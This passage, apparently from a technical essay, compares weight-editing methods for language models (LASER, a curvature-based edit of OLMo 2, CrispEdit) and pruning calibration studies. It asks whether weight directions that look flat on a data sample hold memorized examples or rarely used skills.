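Deleting small singular values can harm language models, but it can also improve their factual answers. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) use LASER to replace one weight matrix with a low-rank version that keeps only its largest singular values. They try many layers and ranks, choose the best combination for each model and task on 20% of the data, and report accuracy on the other 80%. In every case below, the best choice was the input matrix of a late MLP. Layer numbers start at 0, so GPT-J's last layer is 27 and Llama 2's is 31.

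| Model | Test | Before | After | Layer | Rank kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | CounterFact | 13.1% | 24.0% | 27 | 1% |
| GPT-J (6B) | WikidataQA | 51.8% | 65.9% | 27 | 1% |
| GPT-J (6B) | HotPotQA | 19.6% | 19.5% | 27 | 10% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | CounterFact | 35.6% | 37.6% | 28 | 5% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | WikidataQA | 59.5% | 62.0% | 27 | 1% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | HotPotQA | 16.5% | 17.2% | 27 | 20% |

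RoBERTa, an older and smaller model, gained between 0.6 and 2.7 points on the same tests. In GPT-J, the gains on CounterFact came mainly from facts that rarely appear in the training data. Perplexity rose slightly, from 4.8 to 5.0.

On questions that LASER corrected, the original GPT-J had often answered with a common word such as "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the components with small singular values, the model gave either common words or wrong answers of the right type, such as the wrong language for a question about someone's mother tongue. They suggest that these components add conflicting answers, which cancel out and leave a common word as the top prediction.

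Part of the conflict with the curvature edit may come from the choice of layer. In GPT-J, reducing the rank of MLP matrices made factual answers worse in early layers and began to help only around layer 20 of 28. The curvature edit changes layers 23 to 25 of 32 in OLMo 2, at about the same relative depth. LASER's best layers for facts are later. By then, the model may have already retrieved the fact, so that the last layers mostly affect whether it writes the answer or a common word first.

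The ranking of directions seems less important. Sharma and colleagues also improved GPT-J's factual accuracy by deleting the individual weights with the smallest absolute values. Removing a helpful layer's matrix entirely could beat leaving it intact, though the low-rank version did better. Much of LASER's benefit therefore comes from weakening a late layer, however one chooses the parts to delete. The SVD edit of OLMo 2 would test this, but Merullo and colleagues report no fact scores for it.

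The scoring method explains some of the gain on CounterFact. GPT-J could generate only one token, so an answer beginning with "the" was marked wrong regardless of what would have followed. Llama 2 could generate up to ten tokens and gained only 2.0 points. But the one-token limit can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-J gained 14.1 points on WikidataQA, where it could also generate up to ten. The probability of the correct answer on CounterFact also rose, typically from about 0.3% to 0.6%.

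The two edits were also chosen for different purposes. The standard LASER search covers seven ranks for each of two MLP matrices in every layer, a total of 392 edits of GPT-J, and selects the one that most improves the answers. The curvature edit's settings were chosen to suppress recitation while preserving ordinary prediction. LASER shows that some deletions improve recall, but other deletions could still harm it.

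Rare facts gain most from LASER but seem to lose most from the curvature edit. This could be because the correct answer to a question about a rare fact tends to score close to its strongest competitor. An edit could then fix a wrong answer by removing support for the competitor, or break a right one by removing support for the correct answer. One could test this by applying both edits to the same matrices of one model and tracking the scores of the correct answer and its competitors.

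### Writing new facts into flat directions

The reverse operation adds facts to the flat directions instead of deleting what is there. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, fine-tune a model on new facts but allow the weights to change only along directions with low curvature on a sample of ordinary text. If Q is the gradient of the loss on the new facts with respect to a weight matrix, they replace it with

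Q_proj = U_G [(U_GᵀQU_A) ⊙ M] U_Aᵀ

This uses the same K-FAC basis as the curvature edit, but M is 1 for flat pairs and 0 for sharp ones. The sharp pairs, which together account for a chosen share of the curvature mass, stay fixed.

In the worked example with a total curvature mass of 55, protecting 90% of it blocks both pairs that respond to (1, 1). Suppose fine-tuning would add a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), which changes the first output by 1 for both (1, 1) and (1, −1). After projection, the added matrix has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (0, 0). It still changes the first output by 1 for (1, −1), but it no longer changes the output for (1, 1). If the new fact produces the activation (1, −1) and ordinary text produces (1, 1), the model can learn the fact without changing its output for ordinary text.

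Ikram and colleagues first tested the idea in a small network trained on handwritten digits and then on pictures of clothing. Projections based on K-FAC preserved digit accuracy nearly as well as those based on exact curvature, while projections based only on activations did worse.

They then made 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct, changing five MLP down projections and measuring curvature on Wikipedia text. The table shows how often the model gave the new answer in its own generated text, with and without a prompt that framed the query as a question to answer. ZsRE and WikiBigEdit are collections of facts to insert. AlphaEdit is an existing method that avoids changing a layer's response to a reference set of activations.

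| Method | ZsRE, framed | ZsRE, unframed | GSM8K after | WikiBigEdit, framed | WikiBigEdit, unframed | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.1% | 2.9% | 73.5% | 9.3% | 16.4% | 73.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46.8% | 9.9% | 50.0% | 23.3% | 4.2% | 59.0% |
| Fine-tuning one chosen layer | 69.5% | 25.2% | 75.5% | 50.4% | 16.7% | 73.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 48.1% | 45.5% | 72.9% | 73.9% | 58.0% |
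| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 57.4% | 76.0% | 77.0% | 28.4% | 74.0% |

CrispEdit inserts the most facts when the prompt frames the query, but without that framing, a model edited with CrispEdit recalls far fewer of the WikiBigEdit facts than one edited with AlphaEdit. CrispEdit keeps the GSM8K score, and MMLU stays at 69.5% after the ZsRE edits, though the science test ARC-Challenge drops from 58.0% to 55.0%. Fine-tuning one well-chosen layer also preserves general ability without calculating curvature, so edits don't have to be confined to flat directions to be safe.

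The preserved GSM8K score is compatible with the arithmetic losses from the curvature edit, because adding a small change along a flat direction leaves the existing weights there mostly in place, whereas the curvature edit deletes them. The two methods also change different matrices.

The reference text can affect which abilities survive this kind of editing. *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied AlphaEdit and a related method, MEMIT, both of which use reference activations but no gradients. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits, Qwen3 8B scored 10.9% on GSM8K when the activations came from Wikipedia and 79.9% when they came from text the model had generated itself. With Wikipedia, scores held up on encyclopedic tests but collapsed on mathematics and coding. CrispEdit kept its GSM8K score with Wikipedia text, but after fewer edits and in a different model.

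CrispEdit may still damage facts already stored in the model. If rare facts occupy the flat directions, writing thousands of new facts there should overwrite some of them. Ikram and colleagues' tests of general ability would probably miss this, since none of them measures recall of obscure facts without answer options. Running PopQA before and after the edits would show whether the new facts displace old ones.

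## Are flat directions memories or just rarely used weights?

A direction looks flat when changing the weights along it barely affects the average loss on a sample of data. This can happen for at least three reasons. The direction may store one particular training example, such as a Bible verse or a wrong label. It may store knowledge or a skill that is relevant to few inputs, such as the name of a small company's chief executive. Or the sample may contain too little of the text for which the direction matters. For example, directions for French grammar would look flat on a sample of English prose, even if many people use the model in French.

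The published edits of language models can't fully separate these readings. Merullo and colleagues measured curvature on one mixture of OLMo training text and deleted all the flat parts of each matrix together. Recitation, arithmetic and fact recall all got worse, which is consistent with all three readings. The edit removes very many parts, so recitation may depend on some of them and arithmetic on others. Goodfire associates low curvature with memorized content "and other rarely-used patterns", which allows for this possibility.

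Directions that store random labels are the clearest case of weights holding particular examples, since no other input needs them. But even here, the choice of sample matters. In the ResNet-20 that Bernstein and colleagues edited, the separation was much cleaner when the sample left out mislabelled images.

### Changing the sample

Suppose a matrix has only four directions. All text uses the first, only prose uses the second, only arithmetic uses the third, and only one memorized passage, which makes up 0.1% of the prose, uses the fourth. The table shows each direction's average curvature when arithmetic makes up 1% of the sample and when it makes up 20%.

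| Direction | Curvature where used | Average with 1% arithmetic | Average with 20% arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All text | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prose only | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic only | 10 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| One memorized passage | 50 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The arithmetic direction becomes twenty times sharper, although the model hasn't changed. In the first case, an edit that keeps 75% of the curvature mass would delete the arithmetic direction and keep the prose direction. In the second, it would keep the arithmetic direction and delete the prose direction, because the cutoff is a fixed share of the total. The edit would delete the memorized passage's direction in both cases.

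K-FAC could exaggerate the change. If activations and gradients along the direction are both zero outside arithmetic, K-FAC squares the share of arithmetic. Its estimate would then rise from 10 × 0.01² = 0.001 to 10 × 0.2² = 0.4, a factor of 400. The rise would be smaller if other text also produced activations or gradients along the direction.

The added arithmetic could also help distinguish a skill from a memory if the sums are absent from the training data. New sums should increase the loss curvature along a direction that holds a general method for adding, but barely affect one that holds a single memorized sum.

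No published experiment appears to have varied the sample this way for a curvature edit of a language model, so the prediction is untested.

### Evidence from pruning

The nearest evidence comes from pruning, which also uses a small text sample to decide what to remove. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) used SparseGPT to remove 60% of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B. Each run used 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens, and only the source of those sequences changed. The table shows how much of its original score the pruned model kept. The general category combines TriviaQA with two versions of a test in which the model predicts a passage's last word.

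| Text sample | General | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text (C4) | 60.7% | 14.5% | 0.4% |
| Maths problems (MetaMath) | 46.2% | 52.2% | 19.9% |
| Mixture with extra maths | 59.6% | 45.1% | 23.5% |
| Mixture with extra code | 58.1% | 21.8% | 59.8% |
| Equal mixture | 59.7% | 37.8% | 52.3% |

When the sample is web text, the pruned model appears to have almost no ability to write code, but with a different sample it keeps more than half of that ability at the same level of pruning. Switching from web text to the maths-heavy mixture triples the mathematics score and lowers general ability by only about one point, so the trade-off is milder than in the example with four directions. Scores on commonsense questions stay between 82% and 86% whatever the sample.

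Unlike the curvature edit, SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones, which could explain some of the gain in mathematics. Results were mixed with Wanda, a pruning method that makes no such adjustment. Replacing web text with maths problems raised the mathematics score only from 12.4% to 17.9% in Llama 3.1 8B, but from 28.2% to 52.9% in Qwen2.5 7B.

The kind of processing in the sample seems to matter as well as the topic. Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Think Before You Prune*, pruned half the weights of a 7-billion-weight reasoning model. Using worked maths solutions as the sample instead of ordinary training text raised accuracy on hard maths tests by 7.1 to 8.4 points but lowered it by 2.2 points on graduate-level science questions. Solutions the model had written itself, including its long reasoning, did better on nearly every test. Without the reasoning,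 they did no better than the ordinary solutions. *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?* (2024) similarly found that adding worked steps to the sample preserved arithmetic better but worsened the average over other tasks.

*Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) reports that accuracy on logical reasoning stays fairly stable across samples, while accuracy on some question answering varies a lot. One of its two examples of logical reasoning is a set of science questions, so the result is only loosely comparable with the logic puzzles that OLMo 2 could still solve after the edit. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if nearly any text uses the weights for basic reasoning but only certain text uses those for sums or code.

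### When useful knowledge has to be memorized

A memory of one example can also be useful knowledge. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats each class of data as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed from one angle. When many subpopulations are rare, a training set contains exactly one example of some of them. If nothing else in the data reveals that example's label, a model can get the label right only by memorizing it.

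Whether memorizing a label helps depends on how rare the example's subpopulation is. If the subpopulation makes up about 1/n of the data, where n is the number of training examples, more members will probably turn up later, and the label will help with them. If it is far rarer, the memorized label is useless. One example isn't enough to tell the two cases apart, so a learner has to memorize both kinds to be accurate.

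Feldman's main theorem puts a price on not doing so:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples not fitted)

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The chance that a subpopulation appears exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, and τ₁ is the average frequency of those that do. Feldman works out a case with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, where the frequencies follow Zipf's law (the kth most common subpopulation is 1/k as frequent as the most common one). Then τ₁ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. A model that guesses their labels among ten classes gets a tenth of them right, so the extra error is about 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or 7 percentage points. The lowest possible error in this case is about 15%.

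The theory also explains why the vision transformer's improvement is a poor guide to what happens when a language model loses facts. A vision model that forgets a wrong label on an ordinary photograph of a dog can use what it learned from thousands of other photographs to label it correctly, but a language model that forgets a rare fact may know nothing that could replace it.

Experiments support the theory that memorization can be useful. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* found that removing the most memorized training texts lowered test accuracy more than removing random ones. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* argues that memorizing rare examples also helps a network handle new combinations of their features.

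This makes it hard to identify worthless memories from the training examples alone. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) notes that useful rare examples can be statistically indistinguishable from outliers and mislabelled ones. The survey *SoK: Memorisation in machine learning* (2023) says that both kinds strongly influence the model's predictions on those same examples, but only the useful ones strongly influence its prediction on some test example. Curvature averaged over a sample has the same limitation, because a direction that matters for two inputs in a million will look about as flat as one that matters for a single input.

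### Larger models keep rare skills

A general skill can also be rare. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, study a simple linear network that learns several regression tasks at once but has room for only N features. They prove that the best network keeps the N features with the highest utility, which is

utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature within the task

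Suppose 95% of the examples come from one task and 5% from another, and the features of each task have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. If a feature's utility is its strength times its task's frequency, the common task's first five features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, and the rare task's main feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for only the four most useful features learns nothing about the rare task, even with unlimited data. With room for five, it learns the rare task's main feature. Average curvature also combines how often a direction matters with how much it matters, so deleting flat directions may remove some of what only a larger model can learn.

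Huang and colleagues tested the idea by training OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on ordinary text and inserting examples of two invented tasks. One task was to compare two tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was modular addition with random tokens standing for numbers. Each task had 10,000 possible examples, half of which never appeared in training. The insertion rate ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches.

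Only the larger models learned the rare tasks, and they also answered held-out examples correctly, so they had not only memorized answers. The smaller models improved briefly after seeing examples of a rare task, then lost the improvement as training on other text continued. In the neurons that mattered most for the comparison task, the cosine similarity between the gradient from other text and the direction that improved the task was about 0.10 in a model with 20 million weights and almost zero in one with 1 billion.

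This is good evidence that a general rule can occupy weights that ordinary text rarely disturbs. Directions in these weights would probably look flat in a sample of ordinary text, although Huang and colleagues did not measure curvature. They also suggest that remembering individual examples for longer lets a larger model accumulate enough of them to find the rule. If so, the same weights could hold a few memories early in training and a general rule later.

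### A reasoning model without the knowledge

In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued that language models memorize too well and that their memories distract them from general patterns. He would like to remove most of the memory and keep a "cognitive core" that contains the "algorithms for thought" and looks up facts when it needs them. He guessed that a billion weights could be enough.

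Goodfire presents the curvature edit as progress on this idea, and the benchmarks give that claim some support. The edited OLMo 2 loses many facts but still does well on logic puzzles and on questions whose answers are in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues suggest that smaller models might be able to specialize in reasoning.

But the edited model is not a cognitive core. It still answers most TriviaQA questions without help, so its reasoning has survived the loss of only some of its knowledge. It is also no smaller than the original, and it is much worse at arithmetic, which a reasoning model would presumably need, although a calculator could replace some of that ability.

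The edit is also weak evidence that memories interfere with reasoning. If they did, removing them should make the model reason better, but the gains on logic tasks were small and could be chance. The evidence is stronger in the vision transformer and the small regression transformer, where the memories competed directly with a general solution. Most facts in a language model don't compete with logic in this way.

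Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, predicts that the cognitive core hypothesis is wrong because knowledge is integral to thinking. Karpathy partly agrees. He says a model that had to look everything up couldn't think in its head, and he would keep a basic curriculum of knowledge in the model. They therefore disagree mainly about how much knowledge reasoning needs. Measuring reasoning as increasing amounts of factual knowledge are removed would help settle this, but the published benchmark results cover only one edit strength.

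The work on rare tasks suggests that making models smaller won't by itself produce a core, because a small model trained on the same data loses rare skills as well as rare facts. However, Huang and colleagues chose tasks that the small models could learn from a different mix of data, and they suggest that showing a model a task more often may be more efficient than enlarging the model. Karpathy's proposal also relies on better data. He thinks current models are so large because internet text is poor, and he expects a small core to learn from a refined dataset, probably with a larger model as its teacher.

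### Reasoning and recall in the activations

Reasoning and recall also differ in a model's activations. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, collected questions that mainly need reasoning, such as GSM8K problems, and questions that mainly need recall, such as those in PopQA. They recorded the activations at the last token of each question and subtracted one average from the other:

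r = (average activation for reasoning questions) − (average activation for recall questions)

In models from four families, including OLMo 2 7B, the direction r separated the two groups across several subjects and languages. The separation was gradual. GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each exam question needed, and this rating had a rank correlation with the activation along r of 0.84 in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B. Programming tasks, which need both reasoning and recall, fell near the boundary.

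Hong and colleagues then added a multiple of r to the activations while the model answered. Moving Llama 3 8B towards reasoning raised its GSM8K score from 49.0% to 53.1%, and moving it towards recall raised its PopQA score from 33.4% to 35.6%. The results for OLMo 2 are harder to interpret because it scored only 11.5% on GSM8K before any change, compared with 67.5% in Merullo and colleagues' tests. The test setup may have greatly understated its ability.

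Hong and colleagues count arithmetic as reasoning, and GSM8K problems produce activations on the reasoning side, but in the edited OLMo 2, arithmetic fails along with recall. Both results can hold because r describes the model's state just before it starts to answer. A model could recognize that a question requires several steps and then use narrow, seldom-used weights for the sums in them. The sheep problem, where the edited model reasoned correctly and then added wrongly, fits this explanation. Both studies used OLMo 2 7B, so researchers could check whether the edit changes the activation along r.

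Another of their tests could help show what the curvature edit removes. GSM-Symbolic takes 100 GSM8K problems and changes details such as the numbers to produce 5,000 new ones. When Hong and colleagues pushed models away from reasoning, accuracy fell more on the new versions than on the originals, possibly because the models had seen the originals in training. A curvature edit that mainly removes memorized answers should instead lower accuracy more on the originals.

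### A continuum or two different things?

The best argument for a continuum is that pieces of knowledge differ by degree in how many inputs use them. A memorized phone number helps with one input, the name of a company's chief executive with a few, the capital of France with many, and grammar with nearly all. Feldman's theory has no sharp boundary either, since a memorized example becomes gradually more useful as its subpopulation becomes more common. Benchmark scores after the curvature edit show a similar gradient. The model keeps 95% to 106% of its original score on logic, 93% to 99% on open-book questions and 74% to 86% on closed-book questions, with mathematics lower still and recitation far below that.

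Two distinct mechanisms could still produce gradual differences across tasks. If a model answers some questions in a test by looking up a stored answer and others by applying a rule, the test's average will fall between the two, even if each answer comes from only one mechanism. The gradual separation in activations could arise the same way. But the large gap between mathematics and recitation isn't good evidence for two separate mechanisms, because a single wrong token can spoil an exact recitation.

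The argument for a real difference between memories and rules is that only rules help with new inputs. A network can't use one image's random label to classify another image, but it can use a rule for addition to work out sums it has never seen. This difference holds however often each is used. The preamble of the US Constitution is one fixed text even if a model recites it often, and modular addition with invented symbols is a rule even if it comes up only once in ten training batches. Curvature measures how much the loss on the sample depends on a direction, so it can give a rare rule and a rare memory the same score.

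The OLMo models trained on the invented tasks would allow a direct test, because half of the examples never appeared in training. If deleting flat directions lowers accuracy only on the training examples, those directions held memories. If it also lowers accuracy on the held-out examples, they were part of the rule. Repeating the edit with more held-out examples in the curvature sample would then show whether those directions had looked flat only because few examples in the first sample used them.
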